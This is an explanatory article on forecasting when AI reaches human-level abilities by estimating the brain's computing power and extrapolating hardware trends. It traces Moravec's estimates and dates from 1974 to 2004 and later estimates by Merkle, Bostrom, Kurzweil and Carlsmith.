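# Forecasting AI milestones by matching computing power to the brain

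## What it means to match a computer to a brain

Since the 1970s, a few researchers have forecast what machines will be able to do, and when, by estimating how much computing a brain does and when computers will match it. The best known of these forecasts come from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, counts their work among the classic analyses of when advanced AI might appear.

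Such a forecast has three parts: an estimate of the brain's computing power, a trend in the computing power of machines that the forecaster extends until it reaches the estimate, and a claim about what machines will be able to do once they compute as much as a brain. Neuroscience bears on the estimate, and the economics of chips bears on the trend. The third part depends on how people come to build intelligent machines, and an error there can make the forecast wrong by decades even if the estimate and the trend are right.

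### From neurons to operations per second

The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these done per second. In this field, "compute" means either computing power or an amount of computing. Moravec counted in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), so his 100 million MIPS is 10^14 instructions per second. Instructions and FLOPs differ, but these forecasts use orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and the difference is small compared with the other uncertainties.

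Brains do not do arithmetic on decimal numbers, so any figure in FLOP/s is a translation, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out. The most common translation starts from the way neurons signal. A human brain has somewhat under 100 billion neurons. When one fires, a brief electrical spike travels down its output fibre to the synapses, the junctions where it meets other neurons. At each synapse the spike nudges the receiving neuron's voltage up or down by an amount that depends on the strength of that synapse. The simplest model treats this nudge as adding one number to another, which is one FLOP. The brain's compute is then

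number of synapses × average firing rate × FLOP per spike at a synapse.

Carlsmith assumes that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and that each spike takes one FLOP to process. Multiplying these figures gives 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s for processing spikes at synapses.

All three inputs are uncertain. Many older estimates assumed that neurons fire about 100 times a second, which alone raises the answer a hundredfold. Carlsmith prefers the low rates mainly because spikes use energy. By one calculation he cites, an average of 1.8 spikes per second in every neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. One FLOP per spike is also open to dispute, since it leaves out the way a synapse's effect rises and decays over some milliseconds, and one author he reviews allows 40 FLOP for that alone. Published estimates for the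 whole brain differ by many orders of magnitude, mostly because researchers disagree about how much biological detail matters.

It is also somewhat unclear what such a number measures. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you can inspect is made of steel. You might work out that 100,000 bricks would do the job of that steel, but you would not learn the smallest number that could work, because the steel bridge may be a wasteful design. It is also unclear what it would mean for some number of bricks to be "equivalent" to the steel bridge. Carlsmith's own figure, 10^15 FLOP/s, is an estimate of how much compute would be enough. He thinks it more likely than not that a machine with that much compute could do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses the "brain-equivalent" as a unit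 of reference, without claiming that a machine of that speed would reproduce a mind.

FLOP/s also leaves out memory and the speed at which data moves between memory and processor. A processor does nothing useful while it waits for data, so a machine can match the brain's figure on paper and still fall short of it in use. Carlsmith assumes that the other resources are in place, but in practice they often are not. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues conclude in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) that memory and the links between chips are now the main hardware bottlenecks for simulations of mammalian brains.

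### Running a system and training it

The figures so far describe running compute, the operations per second that a brain or a trained system uses while it works. Modern AI systems must first be trained, and training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Carlsmith notes that ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times more.

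The brain's rough counterpart to training compute is its lifetime compute, which is its operations per second multiplied by the seconds it spends growing up. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 10^24 FLOP by the age of thirty. A single machine of the same speed would also take thirty years to do this, while a thousand of them working together would take under twelve days.

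Brain parity is the point at which a machine's compute equals the estimated compute of a brain or brain region. The term is ambiguous unless it specifies running or training compute. Moravec (1998) distinguished the two in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He expected large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as any that would fit in a robot, to do the learning and then copy the results into many cheaper machines.

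### From a ratio to a date

If machine compute doubles at a steady pace, the date of parity follows from one line of arithmetic:

**years to parity = doubling time × log2(target ÷ present compute)**

The base-2 logarithm gives the number of doublings needed to reach the target. Suppose the largest training runs use 10^21 FLOP and the target is 10^24, the lifetime figure above. The ratio is 1,000, and log2(1,000) is just under 10, so if compute doubles every six months, parity is about five years away. The training compute of notable AI models has doubled roughly every six months since 2010, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, a database last updated in September 2025.

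Because the target sits inside a logarithm, large errors in it do surprisingly little damage when compute is growing fast. A tenfold error moves the date by log2(10), or 3.3 doublings. What that means in years depends on the doubling time:

| Error in the target | Doublings | Six-month doubling | One-year doubling | Two-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
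| 100 times | 6.6 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 | 5.0 years | 10.0 years | 19.9 years |

A forecaster who does not know whether the brain runs at 10^13 or 10^15 FLOP/s is uncertain about the date by 13 years if machines' computing power doubles every two years, and by just over three years if it doubles every six months. This limited effect on the date is the method's main defence against the objection that nobody knows how much a brain computes.

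An error in the assumed doubling time affects every doubling between now and the target. In an exchange with critics, Moravec sketched a model in which a researcher's computer starts at 100 MIPS and has to reach 100 million MIPS, a factor of a million, or 20 doublings. He assumed one doubling a year and got 20 years. At 18 months per doubling, the same model gives 30 years, and at two years it gives 40.

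Doubling times have changed over the years. According to Moravec, computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. The growth rate of training compute has also varied. Epoch AI found that growth at the frontier had slowed to 4.2 times a year after about 2018, and its later figure for frontier language models is about 5 times a year since 2020. Longer training runs have contributed about a third of the total growth since 2018. Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, and on current trends runs would reach that limit around 2027. Growth could then slow unless developers add chips faster.

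### Which part of the brain, and which machine

A forecaster also has to decide how much of the brain the machine must match. For a machine that only has to see, the visual areas may be the right comparison. If those areas do a tenth of the brain's computing, computers would match them 3.3 doublings before they match the whole brain. Moravec scaled up from the retina and estimated that the whole brain does 100,000 times as much computing. That is a gap of 16.6 doublings, or nearly 17 years at his one-year doubling time and 33 years at a two-year one.

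The choice of machine matters as much. Moravec noted in 1998 that the biggest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate for the brain. He still based his forecast for humanlike machines on when a $1,000 computer would match the brain, because he thought nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do. In a model he sketched, 1,000 researchers with an ordinary workstation each reach the target in year 20. If the funder dismisses half of them and doubles the computing budget of the rest, they reach it in year 19. With 125 researchers, the date is year 17. With ten researchers on $10-million-a-year supercomputers, it is year 14 if ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in that time, which Moravec doubted.

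The usual yardstick today is the largest training run. Unlike both of these machines, it is measured in total FLOP, so the matching quantity in the brain is lifetime compute. A $1,000 computer improves only as chips get cheaper, whereas Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute to increased spending, which can speed up or stop for reasons unrelated to chips.

The table below shows when each kind of machine matches one brain, using Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The first two rows use his 2020 hardware figures of about 10^14 FLOP/s for a $10,000 Nvidia V100 chip and about 4×10^17 FLOP/s for Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost around $1 billion. The $1,000 row assumes that $1,000 buys a tenth of a V100's computing power, and that compute per dollar doubles every two years. The last row is projected backward from Grok-3, xAI's model of February 2025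 and the first in Epoch AI's data above 10^26 FLOP, assuming that training compute grew fivefold each year.

| Machine | What it must match | Known point | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 computer | running compute, 10^15 FLOP/s | about 10^13 FLOP/s in 2020 | about 2033 |
| Supercomputer | running compute, 10^15 FLOP/s | about 4×10^17 FLOP/s in 2020 | before 2020 |
| Largest training run | lifetime compute, 10^24 FLOP | above 10^26 FLOP in February 2025 | about 2022 |

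These calculations are rough, but the spread of more than a decade comes entirely from the choice of machine. Two forecasters who agree on every fact about brains and chips could therefore publish dates that far apart.

### What parity is supposed to bring

Authors have held at least three versions of the linking rule. In the weakest, parity is necessary, so machines will not have the ability before they have the compute. In a stronger version, compute sets the pace of progress, and researchers succeed at roughly the time parity arrives. In the strongest, parity is sufficient, and the ability comes with the hardware or very soon after. If the trend crosses the estimate in 2030, the forecasts are "not before 2030", "around 2030" and "by 2030". Readers need to know which version a forecaster holds, because the same later events can refute one version but not another. If the ability appears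 long before parity, that counts against parity being necessary. If it is still missing decades after parity, that counts against parity being sufficient but not against its being necessary.

A computer may not need as much computing power as the brain to match its abilities. In the discussion that Hanson began in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the computer scientist Wlodzislaw Duch called speed "just one necessary condition" and the proper structure of the machine the other. But the bridge example shows why counting synapses does not establish that a given speed is necessary. Even if 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, a cleverer program may manage with less. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed the computers of the early 1970s were already fast enough and that theoretical breakthroughs were missing.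 For some tasks, matching the brain's computing power is plainly unnecessary. Pocket calculators beat people at arithmetic with a minute fraction of it, because brains are very bad at arithmetic. Matching it can be necessary only for tasks that the brain does efficiently and with most of its resources. Carlsmith reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano expected at least some tasks to be like that, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

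Moravec (1998) opens *Power and Presence* with the pacing version, stating that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. He reasoned that evolution produced intelligence by trial and error, in small steps that were each useful, and that engineers can take similar steps as soon as their computers allow. The economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer sets the pace, the typical researcher's or the best one available to anybody. He also questioned Moravec's evidence. Moravec had drawn his examples of progress keeping step with hardware from chess, vision, speech and handwriting, and Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided those fields precisely because they thought processor speed limited progress there. Those researchers worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much a program knows, where faster machines might not help.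 Moravec replied that they had underestimated how much unconscious computation lies beneath human thought. He conceded, however, that if a few researchers suddenly received enormous computers, other bottlenecks would become more important. The pacing rule is therefore a claim about periods when people, money and data grow along with the hardware, and a weaker guide to periods when compute grows much faster than they do.

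Few people openly argue that matching the brain's running compute is sufficient for human-level AI. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who also commented on Moravec's paper, guessed that reprogrammable chips had already made the hardware affordable in 1998, leaving "merely" (his quotation marks) a small matter of programming. By Carlsmith's figures, the Fugaku supercomputer had about 400 times the brain's running compute in 2020, but nobody knew how to make it do what a person does. The sufficiency claim is harder to dismiss for training compute, because training turns compute and data into programs that, as Carlsmith puts it, "you wouldn't otherwise know how to make". A forecaster who compares the largest training run with a brain's lifetime compute has therefore included part of the programming in the target. But training also requires data and a learning method, which no amount of compute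 supplies.

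## Moravec's estimates and dates, 1974 to 2004

In the 1970s Moravec was a student at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, writing a program to steer a small vehicle with pictures from a television camera. The laboratory's computer, a PDP-10, ran at about 1 MIPS and took several minutes to process each picture. Moravec decided that it was hopelessly slow, and in 1974 he wrote up his first estimate of how much faster it would have to be. His adviser, McCarthy, thought it was already fast enough, and Moravec recalls him joking that AI lacked "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins" instead.

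### The dispute with McCarthy

Moravec argued his side at length in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), where he compared AI to early aviation. Birds had shown that flight was possible, but a builder with a weak engine had to get every detail of the wing right. Moravec wrote that "with enough power anything will fly", so a builder with a strong engine could start with a poor design and improve it afterwards. In his view, AI researchers had weak computers and spent their time looking for efficient methods that might not exist. He also thought many of the field's leaders were wrong to look for the laws of intelligence before they built anything.

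Moravec estimated in two ways that computers were about a million times too slow to match the brain. One calculation started from vision. He treated the visual system as a stack of simple operations, such as picking out edges, each applied to a whole picture of a million points. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one operation, and the eye takes in about ten pictures a second, so the visual system performs about 10,000 operations a second. The PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec divided this by ten, because a program can skip parts of a picture, and settled on 100,000 PDP-10s for vision alone. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he added that the visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain, so matching the whole brain would take a million.

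The other calculation came from information theory. Moravec measured computing power by the variety of states a device can reach in a second, counted in bits. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to switch on or off a thousand times a second. That gives 4 × 10^13 bits per second, against roughly 10^7 for the PDP-10. But this is a maximum, which a brain would reach only if every neuron switched at random every millisecond. Real neurons fire much less often. By Moravec's own formula, a neuron that fires once a second on average contributes about 11 bits a second instead of 1,000. With that correction the two calculations no longer agree, so their original agreement adds little support to the figure of a million.

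McCarthy replied in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, a computer file dated 29 May 1976 and filed under his initials. He saw no guarantee that the current ideas in AI would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times faster, a thousand times the speedup Moravec was asking for. He also thought that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, with good enough programs. Moravec had written that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems, and McCarthy called this "simply false".

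He then used Moravec's arithmetic to argue against him. If computers lacked only speed, a slow one should still be able to do the job slowly. Processing one picture completely would take a thousand operations at 160 seconds each, or just under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, and the laboratory's newer machine would take about nine hours. By this reasoning, somebody should have been able to demonstrate human-level vision on a single picture, but nobody had.

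Moravec's popular version of the essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), partly answers McCarthy. Moravec had to process tens of pictures, which took hours, before he could tell whether a change to his program had helped. Many promising ideas would have slowed the program by another factor of ten or a hundred, so a single test would have taken days or weeks, and he could not reasonably try them. Researchers thus needed speed to find the right program as well as to run it. On this account, McCarthy was still right that the program was missing, but faster machines might be the way to get it. McCarthy partly agreed, granting that the shortest path to AI "may well include" the millionfold increase.

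The disagreement also depended on which abilities each man had in mind. In his 2000 essay *ripples and puddles*, Moravec conceded that existing hardware could seem sufficient for reasoning, but he called that view "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears deliver megabytes of raw data every second.

### The dates he gave in the 1970s

According to Moravec, the price of an electronic component had fallen tenfold every five years since 1950. In 1976 he expected cheap microprocessors to speed this up, so that prices would fall a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that. A small computer somewhat weaker than the PDP-10 cost about $1,000 in 1976, and a million of them would have cost $1 billion. After the expected thousandfold fall, the same computing power would cost $1 million in 1986. In the popular version, Moravec wrote of reaching human equivalence "perhaps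 by the next decade".

Moravec was already more cautious in *The Endless Frontier*. The best scientific computers cost $10 million each, and he estimated that 10,000 of them, costing $100 billion in total, would match a brain. He now expected costs to fall 10,000-fold in twenty years, which would reduce the total to $10 million by about the end of the century.

The same essay gives a separate date for intelligence that does not depend on how much a brain computes. Moravec counted about 300 million years from the first neurons to worms, a similar period from worms to simple vertebrates, and 300 million more from simple vertebrates to humans. He thought technology was taking similar steps every thirty years, with electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and semi-intelligent machines by 1980. The next step would bring "truly smart machines by 2010". The evidence is thin because he had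 only three dates, one of them still two years in the future, and choosing other milestones would have produced a different interval.

### The retina calculation

By the mid-1980s Moravec had a better way to compare brains with computers. The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does some image processing before sending signals to the brain, and robot vision programs did much the same processing. He could therefore compare a part of the nervous system with a program that did the same job. He used this comparison for his book *Mind Children* (1988) and gave the best-known version in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998).

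The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each carries signals from one small patch of the image and reports edges or motion there, so the retina makes about a million detections per image. It handles about ten images a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection. To do the retina's job, a computer therefore needs

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

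The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so for the whole brain

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

This works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec thought that was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. His estimate was for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without simulating each neuron.

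Moravec's estimate for the retina is much firmer than his estimate for the brain. Researchers knew what the retina does, and he knew from long experience how much computing power equivalent programs needed. To extend the estimate to the brain, he had to assume that other nerve tissue does as much computing for its size as the retina. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he called this "a risky extrapolation" that would have to serve until something better came along.

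It matters how one measures size. In *Rise of the Robots*, an article he wrote for Scientific American in 1999, Moravec used weight. He counted only the 0.02 grams of the retina that process images, which makes the brain 75,000 times heavier and gives nearly the same answer. Counting neurons gives a much lower one. Anders Sandberg, a neuroscience researcher who commented on Moravec's paper alongside Hanson, pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. That would put the brain at 1 million to 10 million MIPS. (Sandberg wrote that Moravec's estimate might be too small, but his ratio implies that it is too large.)

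Moravec replied that volume was the better guide. Two small neurons use about as much of an animal's resources as one neuron twice the size, so he expected evolution to maximize the computing done per unit of volume, however many cells it contained. He admitted that the retina was not typical but did not know whether it did more or less computing for its volume than other brain tissue. It might do more, because vision matters so much and the tissue has to be thin and transparent, or those constraints might have kept it from reaching the best design. Foresight Institute's *Early retirement* adds that the retina does not learn, while much of the brain does, and that the brain contains a lot of wiring. The post treats Moravec's figure as a reasonable upper bound.

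Sandberg also made an estimate without using the retina. He counted about 10^14 links between small columns of neurons in the cortex, assumed 100 spikes per second on each, and allowed one instruction per spike. This gave 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. The firing rate could account for the whole difference, because at one spike per second the same calculation gives 100 million MIPS.

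### Two cross-checks

Moravec offered two other pieces of evidence for 100 million MIPS. One was Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It examined 200 million positions a second on special chips. An ordinary chess program uses about 16,000 instructions per position, so a general-purpose computer would have needed about 3 million MIPS to match its speed, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, and he took the close contest as support for his estimate.

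This is a weak check, since nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If the brain estimate had been ten times lower, the implied efficiency would have been a third, and if it had been ten times higher, a three-hundredth. Neither figure would clearly have counted against the estimate. Deep Blue also played by searching through enormous numbers of moves, which no human player does.

Moravec's other check used memory. He assumed that the brain has 100 trillion synapses and that each stores about one byte, which gives 100 million megabytes. Computers had long had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS of speed. If the same ratio holds for brains, a brain with that much memory would have a speed of 100 million MIPS.

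This check is somewhat better evidence because it does not depend on the retina, and Sandberg thought that experience with neural models supported one byte per synapse. But the ratio of memory to speed reflects what customers want. Moravec observed that a machine with one megabyte per MIPS can run through its whole memory in about a second, which suits people. Video processors have much more speed relative to their memory, and he suspected that flying insects do too. The check therefore gives a reasonable estimate of the brain's memory but provides little information about its speed.

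### How the estimate and the date moved

In 2004 Moravec described how his forecasts had changed. The table follows his account, with calendar dates in place of "about ten years" and "about 20 years".

| Period | Operations per second | How he reached the figure | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | compared switching in the brain with switching in circuits | a million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | about 1984 |
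| End of the 1970s | 10^12 | as before | a supercomputer, with the effort that goes into weapons laboratories | about 2000 |
| Mid-1980s, for *Mind Children* | 10^13 | retina, scaled up by number of neurons | a $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s, for *Robot* | 10^14 | retina, scaled up by volume | a $1,000 personal computer | about 2030 |

The date moved later by about 46 years, and the larger brain estimate explains less than half of that. A hundredfold increase in the estimate adds 6.6 doublings, while going from a machine costing a few billion dollars to one costing $1,000 adds more than 21 doublings. Between Moravec's two books, the estimate rose tenfold solely because he switched from neurons to volume as its basis. The date hardly changed, because computing costs had begun to fall faster in the 1990s.

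Moravec's early forecasts look better in his recollection than in the documents. He remembered imagining an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars. But in his 1976 essay, he expected the same computing power to cost $1 million within ten years.

Moravec turned to cheap machines because the expensive ones never reached AI researchers. AI never got a programme on the scale of Apollo, and the supercomputers went to weapons laboratories and codebreakers. Cheaper special-purpose hardware also disappointed. In 1992 Moravec tried to run his robot program on a Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors, and got at most about 40 MIPS from it, compared with 20 from his desktop workstation. He told Hanson and the other commentators that such machines usually took five years to become usable, by which time ordinary computers offered the same power for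 less.

David Villa, another commentator, thought that a $20 million machine with human-level intelligence would be worth building just to prove it was possible, and that a little more money might take it beyond human level. Moravec answered that the project would cost hundreds of millions and that no sponsor believed in it enough to pay. He argued that computing power grows in proportion to spending but exponentially with time, so he would rather wait. In forecasting a $1,000 machine, he was therefore partly forecasting what sponsors would believe. He acknowledged that this could change if "Microsoft or someone else" gave its researchers far more computing power, but he expected that to speed up the work only somewhat.

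The forecast also depended on computers improving for three more decades. Moravec pointed out that in the mid-1970s, when the smallest details on chips were about 3 micrometres across, engineers had predicted an end to progress, but the industry solved the problems with methods that already existed in research laboratories. Similar warnings returned in 1996, as details approached 0.1 micrometres. He expected existing techniques to last another decade and components based on quantum effects to then replace them. On this basis, he wrote that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

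### His evidence that abilities follow hardware

Moravec cited thirty years of robot vision as evidence that faster computers would bring new abilities. At 1 MIPS, a program could track a white line or a white spot. At 10 MIPS it could follow a complicated grey patch, as cruise missiles did, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. He expected 1,000 MIPS to give a robot a rough sense of three-dimensional space, and 10,000 MIPS to let it find objects in a cluttered scene.

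Moravec's evidence for the higher steps came from slow programs. Researchers could already find objects in clutter with a 10-MIPS computer, but it took about an hour. A machine a thousand times faster would need under four seconds. Moravec could therefore point to the kind of demonstration that McCarthy had asked for in 1976. The steps are approximate. Moravec put road following at 100 MIPS and cited Carnegie Mellon University's Navlab vehicles. But according to *Rise of the Robots*, the Navlab that crossed the United States in 1995, driving itself more than 95 percent of the way, used a 25-MIPS laptop.

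Text and speech recognition had developed in a similar way. Good programs for reading printed text appeared at the end of the 1980s, when common computers reached 10 MIPS. They used hand-written detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, which had a vocabulary of several thousand words and could transcribe speech from any English speaker. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing hardware, and it had learned its word detectors from hundreds of hours of recordings.

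These cases led Moravec to expect that learning would matter more as computers became more powerful. The best programs on a 1-MIPS machine were small and carefully handmade, but a 100-MIPS program had so many adjustable numbers that learning procedures set them better than "overburdened programmers" could. He saw a parallel in biology, where an insect's genes can specify every connection among its hundred thousand neurons, but the human genome has only a few billion bits for 100 billion neurons, so most of the detail has to come from learning.

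Moravec also had an explanation for AI's slow progress before 1990. Computers had improved enormously, but he showed that AI budgets had shrunk just as fast. Researchers went from $10 million machines in the 1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s, all of which ran at about 1 MIPS. After 1990 prices could not fall much further, and computing power started to rise instead. Within a few years machines were reading text, recognising speech and driving across the country.

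Chess serves as a comparison because chess programs had access to the fastest machines throughout those decades. They improved steadily from beginner level in the 1950s to world champion in 1997, while the number of positions they could examine grew ten-million-fold. This is the best evidence Moravec had, since it compares fields with and without fast computers over the same years. But the effect of hardware is hard to separate from other causes, because chess also attracted company money and talented designers, and is unusually well suited to fast search. Hanson's objection that Moravec had picked fields where researchers already thought speed was the limit also applies here.

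### Robots like lizards, mice, monkeys and people

Moravec expected machines to reach human level in stages, rather than all at once when computers reached 100 million MIPS. In *Rise of the Robots* he described four generations of general-purpose robots, each with about the computing power of a more advanced animal than the last. He gave dates only for the lizard-like and humanlike robots. The other two dates below assume even spacing, in line with the "four decades of robot evolution" that he told his commentators to expect from *Robot*.

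| Robot's level | Computing power | What it can do | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 5,000 MIPS | simple chores, exactly as programmed | 2010 |
| Mouse | 100,000 MIPS | improves with rewards and penalties | about 2020 |
| Monkey | 5 million MIPS | rehearses tasks in a simulated world and learns by imitation | about 2030 |
| Human | 100 million MIPS | reasons abstractly and generalises | 2040 |

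Moravec's date for reptile-like robots had already slipped. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he expected a thousandfold increase in computing power over the next decade to make them possible around 2001.

In the table, computing power grows 20,000-fold from lizard to human over thirty years, doubling about every two years. Moravec believed computers were then doubling in power every year. He also expected a $1,000 computer with 100 million MIPS before 2030, so his schedule left about a decade between the hardware and the humanlike robot.

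Moravec's estimates of the wait for the hardware were also inconsistent. The personal computers of 1999 were about a million times too weak, a gap that would take 20 years to close if their power doubled every year. In *Rise of the Robots* he wrote that closing it would take 30 or 40 years "at the present pace", but in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* he gave 20 or 30 years, also at the present pace.

Moravec said that if robots had enough computing power to match the whole brain and still lacked some human or animal skill, he would accept that brains had an ability computers lacked. He did not say how long to wait after parity before concluding this.

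### 2010 or about 2030

In 2021, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against brain-based forecasts in general and cited *Mind Children* as an early example of their failure. He read Moravec as predicting strong AI for 2010. Carl Shulman, Christiano, Gwern Branwen and Jacob Cannell, who have all written about AI forecasting, objected that Moravec had not said this.

In the disputed passage, which is about hardware, Moravec wrote that if computers kept improving at the same rate, $10 million supercomputers would reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010. He thought a humanlike computer needed that much, and he expected $1,000 personal computers to reach it by 2030. In his reading of the passage, Yudkowsky assumes that human-level AI would arrive with the supercomputer. Moravec himself had reasoned this way in the 1970s, when he expected a large project to build the machine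 and develop the programs on it. By the time he wrote *Mind Children*, he had given up on such a project, and his critics found nothing in the book that shows he expected human-level AI from the supercomputer of 2010.

Other passages point to later dates. One section is headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which from 1988 means 2028, and according to a description of *Mind Children*, Moravec also expected machines to reach human equivalence within forty years. Elsewhere in the book he imagined a robot that would work alongside people in half a century, or about 2038. It would reason far better than a person and see and move as well as one.

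The heading could refer to intelligence or only to a sufficiently fast personal computer, and Yudkowsky's critics do not all read it the same way. Moravec's writings of the late 1990s suggest that he distinguished between the two. In his 1998 paper he put the cheap hardware in the 2020s, but he gave machines "another half century" to match people at movement, hand-eye coordination and dealing with others. A year later he gave 2040 as the date for the humanlike robot. But he also told his commentators in 1998 that he was happy to work patiently "towards AI around 2020". His other statements from 1988 onwards put cheap hardware in the 2020s or 2030s and human-level machines between about 2028 and 2048.

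Ten years before *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted in *The Endless Frontier* that there would be smart machines by 2010. He based the date on the pace of evolution. By 1998, he expected robots to have a lizard's abilities by 2010.

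## Later estimates of the brain's computing power, and the dates drawn from them

Since the late 1980s, researchers have estimated the brain's running compute at anywhere from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second. Part of this spread reflects disagreement about neurons, but most of it comes from people estimating two different things. One is the compute needed to simulate a brain by reproducing what its parts do, down to some chosen level of detail. The other is the compute needed to do a brain's job by producing the same outputs from the same inputs, using any method that works. A good enough simulation would also do the job, so the compute it needs is an upper limit for the job, which may need far less. Moravec's retina method was an estimate for the job, since he asked what a vision program needs and ignored how the retina's cells work.

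### Energy and synapse counts

Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, worked out how much signalling the brain's energy supply can support. Many of the fibres that carry spikes have an insulating sheath with a gap about every millimetre, and the spike jumps from gap to gap. At each jump a stretch of the fibre's membrane discharges like a small capacitor and has to recharge. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, took a capacitance of 9 × 10^-13 farads and a voltage of 0.11 volts, which gives

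½ × (9 × 10^-13) × 0.11² = about 5 × 10^-15 joules per jump.

The brain uses about 25 watts, and he allowed 10 of them for signalling, enough to power at most 2 × 10^15 jumps per second.

To turn jumps into synapse operations, Merkle needed the distance between synapses. A person can recognise an image in about a tenth of a second, which leaves time for at most 100 synapses in a row, and the signal travels about 100 millimetres from the eye to the back of the brain. That makes one synapse per millimetre, so one jump equals about one synapse operation. This step is the weakest because it counts only the synapses that a signal passes through one after another, whereas a spike travels down every branch of its fibre and reaches thousands of synapses.

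Merkle also multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses a second, which gives 10^16. His own version of the retina calculation gives 10^12 to 10^14. He concluded that the brain performs between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second. The top of that range is five times his own energy limit. That limit allows each of 10^15 synapses about two spikes a second, close to the ceiling of 1.8 that Carlsmith cites.

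In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the brain's computing power between 10^14 and 10^17. For the upper figure, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, then rounded the result, 2.5 × 10^17, to 10^17. He thought the true value could not be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise. He took the lower figure from Moravec because he expected the cortex to be at least as redundant as the retina, since evolution has probably optimised simple tasks like finding edges more thoroughly than higher thought.

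Bostrom also saw a problem with forecasting from the lower figure. Simulating a brain at 10^14 operations per second requires replacing groups of about 1,000 neurons with something simpler that does the same work. If researchers must build a whole artificial brain before they can design these replacements, they will already have human-level AI by the time they know how. The first such machine might then need closer to 10^17 operations per second.

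Ray Kurzweil's best-known figure also comes from counting synapses. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he assumed 100 trillion connections that each perform 200 calculations a second, or 2 × 10^16 in total. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he gave several more figures, which Carlsmith collects. A model of how the auditory system locates sounds, scaled up to the whole brain, gave 10^14. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region involved in controlling movement, needed 10^8 calculations a second, which is 10,000 per neuron, or 10^15 for the brain. He also gave an upper limit of 10^19 for simulating a particular person's personality, allowing 1,000 calculations for each spike at a synapse.

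Bostrom's and Kurzweil's estimates both count spikes at synapses, and both assume firing rates that now look much too high. With Carlsmith's rate of 0.1 to 1 spike a second, Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 falls to between 10^13 and 10^14, and Bostrom's 10^17 falls to between 10^14 and 10^15. This removes most of their apparent disagreement with Moravec. It supports Moravec less than it seems to, because every estimate of this kind assumes that spikes at synapses are the right thing to count. Carlsmith notes that if this assumption is wrong, none of these estimates is a good guide.

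### How much detail to simulate

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, the project of copying a particular brain into a computer. They estimated the computing power needed at each level of detail. A model of groups of neurons would need 10^15 FLOP/s, and one of individual neurons and their spikes would need 10^18. Including the chemistry of the cells' metabolism would raise the figure to 10^25, and tracking the random behaviour of single molecules would raise it to 10^43.

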